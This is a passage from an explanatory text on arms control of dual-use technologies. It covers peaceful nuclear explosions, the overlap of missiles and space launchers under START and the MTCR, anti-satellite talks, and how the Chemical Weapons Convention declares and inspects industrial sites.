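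Both governments said they were observing the 1974 and 1976 treaties, but the US Senate did not approve them until September 1990. President Carter preferred to seek a complete test ban and feared opponents would use a ratification debate to block it. The Reagan administration said it could not verify the limits and accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1986 President Reagan offered to move towards ratification if Moscow accepted an American system for measuring yields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*.

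Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was largely a pretext for officials who wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete ban, so their account is not neutral, but the seismology supports much of it. American analysts had calibrated their formula for estimating yield mostly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. When they applied it to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. With a suitable correction, the estimates for Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit.

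The two governments rewrote the verification rules before ratifying. The new protocol allowed on-site inspection of peaceful explosions above 35 kilotons and, for those above 50 kilotons, measurement of the yield in the hole. It came into force on 11 December 1990, more than two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

### How the exemption ended

In the United States, the public turned against the programme before diplomats did. Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's Nuclear Fracking Legacy* recounts that protesters gathered near the Rulison gas test in Colorado in 1969 with the slogan "No contamination without representation". Fallout was not the only problem. Nuclear gas extraction would have been profitable only with hundreds of wells, each a radioactive site that needed indefinite monitoring. After the first gas test, the government also raised industry's share of field costs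 from 50 to 90 per cent, which further discouraged sponsors.

Soviet citizens had less opportunity to object because the programme was secret, and people living near the explosions seldom knew about them. Academics and officials did oppose the river diversions on environmental grounds, and by the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned the canal. Newspapers began to report on the explosions later in the decade, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev included them in a moratorium on nuclear tests.

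By then the Soviet Union had already offered to give up the exemption. During renewed talks on a complete test ban in 1977, its delegation informally suggested that each side could use the other's bombs for its engineering projects, or that they could design the bombs together. The Americans showed little interest. Within two weeks Leonid Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a halt to peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted, but the talks failed over other issues.

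A few scientists still saw a market for peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1991 a private Russian company, Chetek, offered to destroy the country's chemical weapons with underground nuclear explosions, but it never won government approval and had disappeared by the end of 1993. When negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in 1994, only China demanded an exemption for peaceful explosions, though it had shown no interest in them before. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, that it rejected the whole idea of peaceful nuclear explosions. China gave way in June 1996.

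The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, any party may ask a review conference, which can meet every ten years, to consider permitting peaceful underground explosions. The ban is not yet legally binding because the treaty has not entered into force.

Diplomats most often argued against the exemption on grounds of verification. No one has found a way to stop a country learning about weapons from its own peaceful explosions. This hardly mattered under the 1974 limit, but under a complete ban even one small explosion would let a country gain knowledge that the other parties had given up.

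The negotiators had understood the problem since 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to an exemption in principle in 1959. Each country's position depended on the state of its own programme. The United States wanted the exemption while Plowshare was growing, and the Soviet Union, which then had no programme, at first called it a way of legalising tests. By 1977 Plowshare had ended and the Soviet programme was active, so the Soviet Union wanted an exemption and the United States opposed one.

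This suggests that the lack of a strong industry mattered more. West Germany and Japan pressed for nuclear power inspections that their industries could accept, while peaceful explosions had the support of a few satisfied Soviet ministries and some American gas companies that were losing interest. No one pressed for a compromise on explosions, so governments had little reason to keep looking for one.

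## Missiles and space rockets

Peaceful nuclear explosions were abandoned partly for lack of customers. Satellite launches had many customers, including armed forces, telephone companies and weather services, and no government proposed giving them up. But rockets at first posed much the same problem as nuclear explosives, because the same device could be used as a weapon or for civilian purposes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first missile able to reach another continent, and six weeks later a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States put its early astronauts into orbit on Atlas and Titan missiles.

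### What the two share, and where they part

A warhead bound for another continent needs almost as much speed as a satellite. Ignoring the air and the height at which the engines stop, the lowest speed that will carry a payload to its target is

v = 7.9 × √(2s ÷ (1 + s)) kilometres per second

where s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth.

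| Destination | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Target 300 km away | 1.7 km/s |
| Target 5,500 km away | 6.1 km/s |
| Target 10,000 km away | 7.2 km/s |
| Low orbit | 7.9 km/s |

A rocket that reaches orbit travels about 10 per cent faster than it would need to hit a target 10,000 km away, so it could carry a heavier load to that target than to orbit. Long-range missiles and space rockets both need powerful engines, light tanks, a way of dropping empty stages in flight and instruments to steer by.

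Missile and space rocket designs diverged because their users have different needs. A launch company can spend days preparing a rocket and fill it just before lift-off with liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C and so cannot be stored in the tanks for long. An army that may have to fire within minutes needs fuel it can leave in place for years, so missile designers moved to solid fuel or to poisonous liquids that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. Armies also put missiles in silos, concrete shafts that can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, a protection that launch companies do not need.

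Missiles need greater accuracy as well. On a 10,000 km flight, a speed error of one metre per second when the engines stop moves the point of impact by about 6 km. The same error in a satellite launch shifts the orbit by a few kilometres, which the satellite can correct with its own thrusters. Finally, a warhead needs a re-entry vehicle, a heat-resistant shell that protects it on its return through the atmosphere and that a satellite doesn't need. A government can practise nearly everything else under the cover of a space programme, but to test a re-entry vehicle properly it has to bring one down from a great height, and other governments can watch for that.

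### From a failed freeze to the first limits

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers stop adding to their long-range missiles. Reconnaissance satellites had already found the main Soviet space sites, but Vaynman and Volpe show from declassified intelligence estimates that the Soviet missile and space programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington therefore asked for inspections of both programmes, and Moscow refused.

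The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse, since the United States then had several times as many long-range missiles and a freeze would have preserved its lead. Soviet diplomats may have objected to inspection only to avoid saying so. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had caught up. Both countries were putting missiles into silos at isolated bases, while their space rockets grew larger, still used liquid fuel and were launched from a few well-known sites with a great deal of equipment around them. A 1971 American estimate treated missiles and space rockets as separate programmes without difficulty.

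The agreement that followed in 1972 froze the number of silos and other fixed launchers for long-range missiles on land. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide its launchers from them. Satellite checks were possible because the agreement counted launchers instead of missiles. Silos stay in one place where satellites can see them, while missiles can be stored out of sight in warehouses. Counting launchers also made it unnecessary to inspect rocket factories.

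Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered more, and their evidence is stronger on the civilian side of the problem, since satellites could already photograph the space sites in 1962 and American analysts still could not tell the two programmes apart. But both changes were needed, because silos made missiles easy to recognise and nobody could have counted them without good photographs.

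### Missiles that carry satellites

In START, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, the two countries agreed to retire large numbers of missiles. A retired missile makes a cheap space rocket, but it can still carry a warhead.

The negotiators ignored the owner's purpose and went by the rocket's ancestry. Under the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, START's full title, if either side had ever tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier. A party could use such missiles to launch satellites, but on these terms:

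| Rule for space launch sites | What it guarded against |
|---|---|
| No more than five sites, at least 100 km from missile bases | a missile base disguised as a spaceport |
| No more than 20 missile launchers at all the sites together, of which ten could be silos or mobile launchers | a reserve force outside the main limits |
| No more missiles at a site than it had launchers | a stock for reloading |
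| No test flights with re-entry vehicles | weapon tests presented as space launches |

In exchange, silos at these sites did not count as deployed, according to the State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*. This concession was small, because START allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Even if a government had managed to secretly fit twenty missiles with the maximum of ten warheads each, it would have added 200 warheads, or about 3 per cent of the limit.

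Space rockets that combined missile stages with other stages needed further rules. Russia was selling launches on a rocket called Start, made from the mobile SS-25 missile with extra stages. In 1995 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties settled such questions, decided that a space rocket with a missile's first stage was subject to the treaty as a missile of that type, but that a rocket using only a missile's upper stages was not subject to it. The commission also agreed that a converted missile with a different size, fuel or number of stages did not become a new type of missile, provided that nobody flew it with a re-entry vehicle. The owner had to supply technical data, development plans and photographs in advance, but did not have to exhibit the rocket to inspectors. The owner could launch the rocket from another country as long as it kept ownership and control.

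These restrictions did not apply to a company that designed its own rocket. Pegasus, an American launcher dropped from an aircraft in flight, has three newly designed solid-fuel stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States told Soviet negotiators in January 1991 that Pegasus was neither a ballistic missile nor a weapon carrier under the treaty's definitions, and they accepted this.

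Russia also removed part of its Nenoksa test range for submarine missiles and declared it a space launch site. The Defense Department's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000) records that the United States accepted the new boundary on the understanding that U.S. inspectors could enter the removed area once. That visit would have confirmed what the site was that day, but afterward the United States had to rely mainly on satellites and Russia's notifications.

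Under a 1997 agreement between Russia and Ukraine, the Ukrainian factory Yuzhmash built a modest business converting surplus SS-18s, among the largest missiles ever deployed, into Dnepr rockets for commercial satellites. Russia's space agency suspended the project and said it would decide its future later, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Suspends Russian-Ukrainian Nuclear Missile Conversion Program*. The United States also converted missiles, but Congress largely reserved them for government satellites because launch companies did not want to compete with rockets that taxpayers had already bought. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

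### An export rule with an exception

START bound two governments that already had every kind of missile. The main restraint on other countries was a limit on what they could buy. In April 1987 seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of supplier countries that now has 35 members. It has no treaty, inspectors or power to punish anyone.

The MTCR's strictest controls cover rockets and pilotless aircraft that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Its founders chose 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as about the shortest distance that would matter in a regional war. These systems and their main parts are Category I, and members start from a strong presumption against exporting them. Members may never export the factories that make Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive goods, most of which have other uses,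 and members have more freedom to export these. In 1993 the members widened the rules to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much smaller (Ozga, 1994). The strong presumption against export now applies to a missile of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for such weapons.

Almost any useful space rocket far exceeds the MTCR's 300 km range threshold, since reaching orbit takes more than four times the speed of a 300 km flight. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, that condition would exclude space launcher programmes, because the MTCR itself describes launcher and ballistic missile technology as virtually identical. In practice, each exporting government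 decides whether it trusts the buyer.

The rules had some success with buyers who depended on imports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up their joint Condor II missile program. Countries with stronger domestic industries were harder to stop.

### India's cryogenic engines

India's civil space agency first put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, the solid-fuel SLV-3, in 1980. The engineer who led the project then moved to the defence ministry's missile programme. The Agni missile, which India first tested in 1989, used a solid-fuel SLV-3 motor as its first stage.

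The international dispute was over a different technology, cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen that has to stay below −253 °C. They power the most efficient kind of upper stage for launching heavy communications satellites. In January 1991 India ordered these engines and the knowledge to make them from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space trading agency. The United States objected that this was a Category I export and in May 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on both the Indian space agency and Glavkosmos.

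The American case was sound under the MTCR's rules, since a complete rocket stage is a Category I item whatever its fuel, and the contract included production know-how. But it was weak as a judgment about weapons. No country has put a hydrogen-fuelled missile into service, because nobody can keep one ready to fire. An American company had also competed for the order, and many Indians suspected a commercial motive.

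Russia gave way in 1993, selling India seven finished rocket stages but withholding the technology. At about the same time, it gained a share of the commercial launch market, under an American quota, and a place in the space station project, both worth far more to it than the Indian contract.

India then spent two decades developing its own hydrogen engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014. By then, India had tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 km. Some of the delay would have happened anyway because hydrogen engines are difficult to build, but the pressure slowed the launcher more than the missile. India joined the MTCR in 2016.

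### Brazil and the guarded launch site

Exporters had more reason to be suspicious of Brazil. Its air force ran the rocket programme, and around 1990 a retired head of the air force's research centre took a team of engineers to Iraq to work on missiles. Western governments withheld guidance equipment and other parts for Brazil's planned satellite launcher, the VLS.

Brazil and the United States settled this when Brazil put a new civilian space agency in charge in 1994, passed an export control law in 1995 and joined the MTCR that October. The United States normally expected new members to give up their Category I missiles, but it let Brazil keep the VLS for peaceful use. Two VLS launches failed in the 1990s, a third rocket caught fire on the pad in August 2003 and killed 21 people, and Brazil later abandoned the project.

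Brazil still had Alcântara, a launch site just south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation adds the most speed to a rocket heading east. Foreign companies wanted to use it, but most commercial satellites contained American parts, and the United States would not let those into Brazil without protection. There and elsewhere, it used technology safeguards agreements, treaties that let foreign rockets and satellites use a launch site under guard.

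The guarding works roughly as follows:

- The hardware arrives in sealed containers, and customs officers accept a written statement of the contents instead of opening them.
- The company works in separate areas of the site, where people approved by the United States control entry day and night.
- Local staff enter those areas only with permission and usually with an escort.
- If a rocket crashes, the host must return the wreckage without studying or photographing it.

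This arrangement resembles managed access with the roles reversed, because the visitor hides its technology and the host agrees not to look. Unusually among these cases, the same measures protect trade secrets and hinder the spread of missile technology. They do not show whether the host is building missiles.

Objections over sovereignty kept Brazil's Congress from approving an agreement signed with the United States in 2000, which barred Brazil from spending its launch income on its own rockets. A 2019 version allowed Brazil to spend the money on its space programme, except on Category I systems, and Congress approved it. A South Korean company made a test launch from Alcântara in 2023. New Zealand signed a similar agreement in 2016, and Rocket Lab, an American company, has since launched there regularly.

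Guards are least useful after an accident. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after lift-off. Chinese personnel reached the wreckage first, and a set of encryption circuits was never found. The US government was more concerned that engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes had helped the Chinese find out why their rockets were failing. It held that this advice could also improve missiles, and Loral settled for $20 million and Hughes for $32 million. Congress moved commercial satellites back under the export rules for weapons, where most of them stayed until 2014. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts.

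### Launches that the Security Council forbade

For North Korea and Iran, the UN Security Council went beyond export controls and restricted the launches themselves. In 2006 it told North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile activities. North Korea fired a rocket in April 2009 and called it a satellite launch, and that June the Council demanded an end to any launch "using ballistic missile technology". Under this wording a launch's purpose no longer mattered, because every satellite launcher uses such technology. After North Korea reached orbit in December 2012 and February 2016, the Council stated explicitly that the ban applied even if a rocket was called a space launcher.

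The wording on Iran was less consistent. A 2010 resolution banned launches that used the technology of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. In 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, a new resolution "called upon" Iran to avoid work on missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them. When Iran launched its Simorgh space rocket in 2017, the United States and three European governments protested, while Russia replied that the resolution contained no binding ban and that the rocket was not designed to carry warheads. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure that restored the older resolutions a month later. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that those resolutions are back in force.

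The evidence that these space programmes led to long-range missiles is mixed. Space launches give engineers practice with large engines and stage separation. But the intercontinental missiles that North Korea first flew in 2017 used a different and more powerful engine than its satellite launchers, and outside analysts believe that its newer space rocket used the missile engine, which would mean the weapons programme was helping the space programme. Even so, banning all launches is far easier than judging each one, since any government with early-warning satellites can detect a violation. A ban also deprives the country of a lawful space industry, a restriction the Council would not have imposed on Japan or India.

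### Washington loosens its own rules

That policy depends on other governments accepting that missiles and space rockets should be controlled together. Van Diepen, a former senior non-proliferation official, argues in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the United States has weakened the case for doing so. The article compares a memorandum of January 2025 with the policy in force since 1993. The old policy discouraged new launcher programmes even in friendly MTCR countries and generally refused to support those outside the MTCR. The new one allows "increased flexibility" for certain partners with strong export controls, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). It still bars help to non-members' military missile programmes, so a non-member may now receive American support for a space rocket but not for a missile. Van Diepen warns that the United States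 will find it harder to stop other countries from claiming the same discretion and selling missile technology to their own friends as space equipment.

The next exception was for drones, which the MTCR's threshold also covers. Since September 2025, the State Department has reviewed drone sales much as it reviews fighter aircraft sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* gave competition from Turkey and China as the reason.

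*The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), issued on 20 August, set a goal of more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. It gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December, to revise their export policies and controls for space transport. Boucher (2026), in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*, reports that Canada will not know its export status before then.

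American space companies also object to the controls. *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials had turned the MTCR's presumption of denial into a flat refusal, even for allies, and that the detailed regulations have barely changed despite promises from three administrations. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* cites South Korea's turn to Russia for launcher technology as a harmful result of the old policy.

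South Korea had also accepted an unusual limit. Its guidelines with the United States barred it from building large solid-fuel space rockets but allowed liquid-fuel ones. The limit was based on the most visible difference between missiles and launchers, and it was simple to check. It also ruled out a cheap kind of rocket for small satellites, and the two governments dropped it in 2020.

The cases of India and South Korea support the complaint that refusing a capable country mostly delays it or sends it to another seller. Condor II shows that refusal can stop a project whose owners need imported parts. Private launch companies may reduce the number of projects that can be stopped this way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) warns that launchers are becoming commercially available. It adds that some new firms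 know little about export controls and could sell to a disguised weapons buyer or accept its investment.

### Satellites that can repair or disable

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but had no inspection system, because American officials were confident that they could tell an orbiting bomb from a scientific satellite. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to manoeuvre up to one another and dock, an ability that can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

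Both superpowers feared an arms race in anti-satellite weapons, and the Carter administration opened talks on a ban in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, then under construction. The Americans refused because they regarded the Shuttle as a civilian craft, but they could not find a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that the Soviet Union might hide weapons on its satellites. The talks stalled in 1979, and new efforts in 1981–82 and 1987–89 also failed.

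In March 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it considered a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons impossible to verify. It argued that spacecraft built for other work could already attack satellites, so inspectors would have to examine them closely, which would expose sensitive military systems and damage civilian ones. By then American forces used satellites to find targets and guide weapons, and shipping companies and surveyors also relied on them. Two Shuttle missions that year illustrated how spacecraft built for other work could reach and capture satellites. In April a crew caught and repaired a faulty scientific satellite, and in November another crew collected two commercial satellites from useless orbits and brought them home.

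A second explanation is political. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration wanted to test its own anti-satellite missile and develop defences in space, so it suited the administration that a ban could not be verified. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks were already stuck before the invasion, even though the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979. Their reply works for 1979 but less well for the 1980s, when a narrower ban covering only tests of purpose-built weapons would have been much easier to monitor.

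Governments eventually returned to the narrower idea of restricting tests. When a missile destroys a satellite, radar on the ground can track the debris, so the test can be detected without inspecting any spacecraft. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests, and 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. The promise is voluntary and does not cover the spacecraft that worried negotiators in 1978. Companies now sell the services of such spacecraft. In 2020 an American one docked with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering, which kept the satellite operating.

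## The chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993 and in force since April 1997, bans a whole class of weapon and allows international inspectors into a mostly private industry with thousands of factories. This goes much further than arms control in space, where governments could not tell a repair satellite from a weapon and so restricted only one visible act, destroying a satellite with a missile.

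### One chemical, two legal meanings

The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, a rule diplomats call the "general purpose criterion". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, policing, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as powering rockets with toxic fuel.

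The convention allows police to keep CS, the common tear gas, and use it against riots, but bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained CS in several instances.

The criterion's coverage of unlisted poisons became important in February 2026, when five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a frog from South and Central America. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, but they gave up on developing it as a painkiller because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX and is on none of the convention's lists. The director-general replied that the ban covers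 any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

The requirement that quantities fit the stated purpose exposes some false claims about intent. A research laboratory could plausibly need five grams of a poison, but not five tonnes. Finding such mismatches requires inspections, however, and millions of people handle toxic chemicals lawfully, too many to inspect them all. The Verification Annex, the detailed rules attached to the convention, therefore uses lists of chemicals and tonnages to identify the sites that firms must declare and inspectors may visit. Everywhere else, governments have to enforce the limits on purpose and quantity through their own criminal law.

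### Schedules and thresholds

The three lists, or schedules, rank chemicals by their danger as weapons and their commercial importance. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, although one of them, a nitrogen mustard, is an old cancer drug. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but modest sales, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because their equipment might also be able to make chemical weapons. It excludes plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

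| Class | Examples | Declaration above, per year | Inspection above, per year | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g in a research laboratory | any declared production facility | 24 hours | no limit |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
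| Schedule 3 | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities | unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors may take up to another 24 hours to write their report. The notice period for Schedule 1 inspections ends when inspectors arrive in the country, and for all other inspections it ends when they arrive at the site.

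A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The UK government licensed 11 organisations to possess or use them in 2025, and only two of those could produce any. The rules for Schedule 2 cover firms that make, process or consume a chemical. For Schedule 3, only producers declare their sites, so a factory that buys phosgene in bulk does not have to report how it uses it.

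Below the thresholds, governments report national totals. Britain collects figures for these totals from firms of any size. In 2025 it received 253 such returns and nine declarations for Schedule 2 sites. It received none for Schedule 3 sites, down from 14 in 1998. Declarations from makers of unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025.

The system depends on governments filing declarations. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that had declarable activities in 2024 and filed a declaration. Of these, 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Belgium was a day late, Indonesia four months and Kuwait a year. The convention has 193 parties, and the OPCW cannot easily tell a country that has nothing to declare from one whose ministry has not asked its companies.

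### A thiodiglycol plant, from declaration to final report

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent for dyes in ballpoint ink and textile printing. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, the blistering agent that armies used in the First World War and Iraq used against Iran in the 1980s. It belongs to the part of Schedule 2 with the highest limits, so a site must declare it above one tonne a year and accept inspection above ten tonnes.

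A British company that makes 400 tonnes of a declarable chemical a year, for example, reports to the national authority, the government office that handles the convention. Each autumn it forecasts how much it will make in the coming year, and early each year it reports what it made, used, imported and exported in the previous one. The office must send the forecast to the OPCW at least 60 days before the new year and the report on past activity within 90 days after the year ends.

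According to the UK National Authority's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, software at the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague selects sites for inspection based on the risk their declarations suggest and the date of their last visit. British Schedule 2 sites have been inspected every three or four years on average. When the OPCW selects a site, the national authority telephones the company at once.

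Two to four inspectors fly to one of six designated airports, where officials check their United Nations passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. Their hosts have 12 hours to get them to the plant. The company then briefs them for up to three hours on the site, its products and its safety rules, and the inspectors agree a plan for the visit.

Inspectors ask to see the production line and its control room, as well as disused plants, waste treatment, workshops, warehouses, the first-aid room and the fire station. Safety equipment is useful evidence because a factory that makes an ink ingredient has little reason to install the gas detectors, air filters and antidotes needed to handle a chemical weapon. Inspectors may look at records and watch staff take stock, but may not operate any equipment.

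Most of the remaining work is accounting. Inspectors draw up a mass balance, much as the IAEA does for plutonium, using records for the last three years. With invented figures, one year might look like this:

| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30 |
| Production | 400 |
| Sales in Britain | −250 |
| Exports | −140 |
| Waste and losses | −3 |
| Expected closing stock | 37 |
| Measured closing stock | 35 |

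The missing two tonnes are 0.5 per cent of output, well within the possible error of a tank gauge. The figures can also balance exactly if the company hides both extra production and its sale. Inspectors therefore compare output with purchases of raw materials and with the days when the plant was shut for maintenance.

Two tonnes of chemical agent would be alarming if a terrorist group had it, but would not equip an army. By comparison, Syria declared 1,300 tonnes. The convention was aimed mainly at military stockpiles, so inspectors can work with accounts that would be too imprecise to be useful for plutonium, where a discrepancy of 8 kg matters.

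After an inspection, the inspectors draft a preliminary report, and the company and the national authority can correct errors and ask the inspectors to remove sensitive business information. Both sides sign it. A final report usually follows within two weeks. There are three grades of difference between the declaration and the findings. The mildest is a request for further information, often about a wrong address or product code. An "issue requiring further attention" means that the government must correct a serious omission. An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not confirm that nobody had diverted chemicals or made a Schedule 1 agent, because records were missing or they could not enter a room. Uncertainties are very rare, and in Britain the company involved would risk prosecution.

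### Keeping the recipe secret

This process does not require the company to explain how its product differs from a competitor's, and managed access lets it hide anything irrelevant to the inspection. UKNA advises firms to use that right sparingly, because routine concealment makes inspectors suspicious.

Sampling would reveal the most confidential information, so it has the tightest limits. Inspectors use it only occasionally, mainly at Schedule 2 sites. Company staff take the sample while inspectors watch, and analysis normally takes place on site. The instrument's software can run in a restricted mode that reports only matches with the OPCW's library of relevant compounds, so the operator never sees the rest of the mixture. British guidance allows samples to be sent to an outside laboratory as a last resort. The United States and India have laws that forbid inspectors to take samples abroad,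 which removes the independent check on disputed results.

At Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW and the government normally conclude a facility agreement after the first inspection, though they can agree to do without one. The agreement sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they will need and where they may take samples, to avoid disputes about them during a 96-hour visit. Sites in the other classes have an agreement only if the government asks for one.

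The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs the handling of information from inspections. Inspectors may collect only what they need, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. The company has a say in how the inspection report is classified. Before leaving, inspectors erase their hard drives while the national authority watches. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the organisation. If one of them leaks a secret, the director-general can lift that person's legal immunity. A special commission can hear disputes between a member state and the OPCW. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable process was leaked could at best pursue the person responsible.

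Someone trying to steal confidential information might target the OPCW's computer networks rather than its inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW reported that it blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026, including at least one advanced attack that could have given outsiders access to confidential information.

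### Why the industry helped

Chemical companies had reasons to want a ban on chemical weapons. In early 1989 the press revealed that a West German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta, which Libya called a pharmaceutical factory. Honest firms feared that they would be associated with such projects and that governments might restrict exports in response.

That September the Australian government brought officials from more than 60 countries to Canberra to meet representatives of the world's chemical producers. In a joint statement, the industry representatives condemned chemical weapons and promised to work with governments towards a global ban. This mattered to the negotiators in Geneva because few of them had visited the kinds of factories they were drafting rules for.

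The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, helped draft the inspection procedures, and its members opened their plants for seven trial inspections. The trials let firms find out which records inspectors would ask for and what they could conceal without defeating the purpose of the visit. Like West Germany's nuclear industry twenty years earlier, the manufacturers obtained limits they could accept, including five days' notice and a 24-hour limit on visits for the largest class of plants. The negotiators also capped how many of these visits a country had to accept each year.

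The convention also gave firms a commercial reason to press their governments to join, because firms in countries that stayed out would lose customers. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 they have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them too. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members require a certificate of peaceful use.

This argument carried weight in Washington in 1997, when several former defence secretaries opposed ratification and other critics warned that inspectors would steal trade secrets. The manufacturers' association answered that it had helped write the safeguards against such theft, and that staying out of the convention would endanger up to $600 million a year in exports. Opponents thought this figure was inflated. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it came into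 force. The industry's support probably did not decide the vote alone, but it did make it hard to argue that the convention would ruin American chemical firms.

Four states were still outside the Convention in September 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. For at least Israel, Egypt and North Korea, military concerns evidently outweigh the lost trade.

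### The inspection record

By the end of August 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They had also watched the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of weapons that states had declared. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023.

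States declared 97 former weapons factories, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. Conversion let a country keep buildings and jobs, but it also left standing a plant that had made weapons. The OPCW kept inspecting converted plants, and in late 2025 it inspected one in Russia and one in Iraq under the rules for sites converted more than ten years earlier.

The annual number of industry inspections has fallen. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) gives 241 as the normal figure before the COVID-19 pandemic. The plan for 2024 and 2025 was 200 a year, and the OPCW confirms that it met the target in 2025, with visits to 39 countries:

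| Class | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 |
| Other facilities | 130 |

The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March the director-general warned that the 2026 programme might not be feasible because of rising travel costs, restrictions in several countries and worsening security. India argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without a larger budget. Its own plants had received 383 by June 2024, according to *Verification*, a guide from its national authority, NACWC. Britain also wants a return to 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). Countries don't usually ask for more inspections of their own plants, but a well-run industry has little to fear from a visit and some interest in seeing its foreign competitors inspected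 too.

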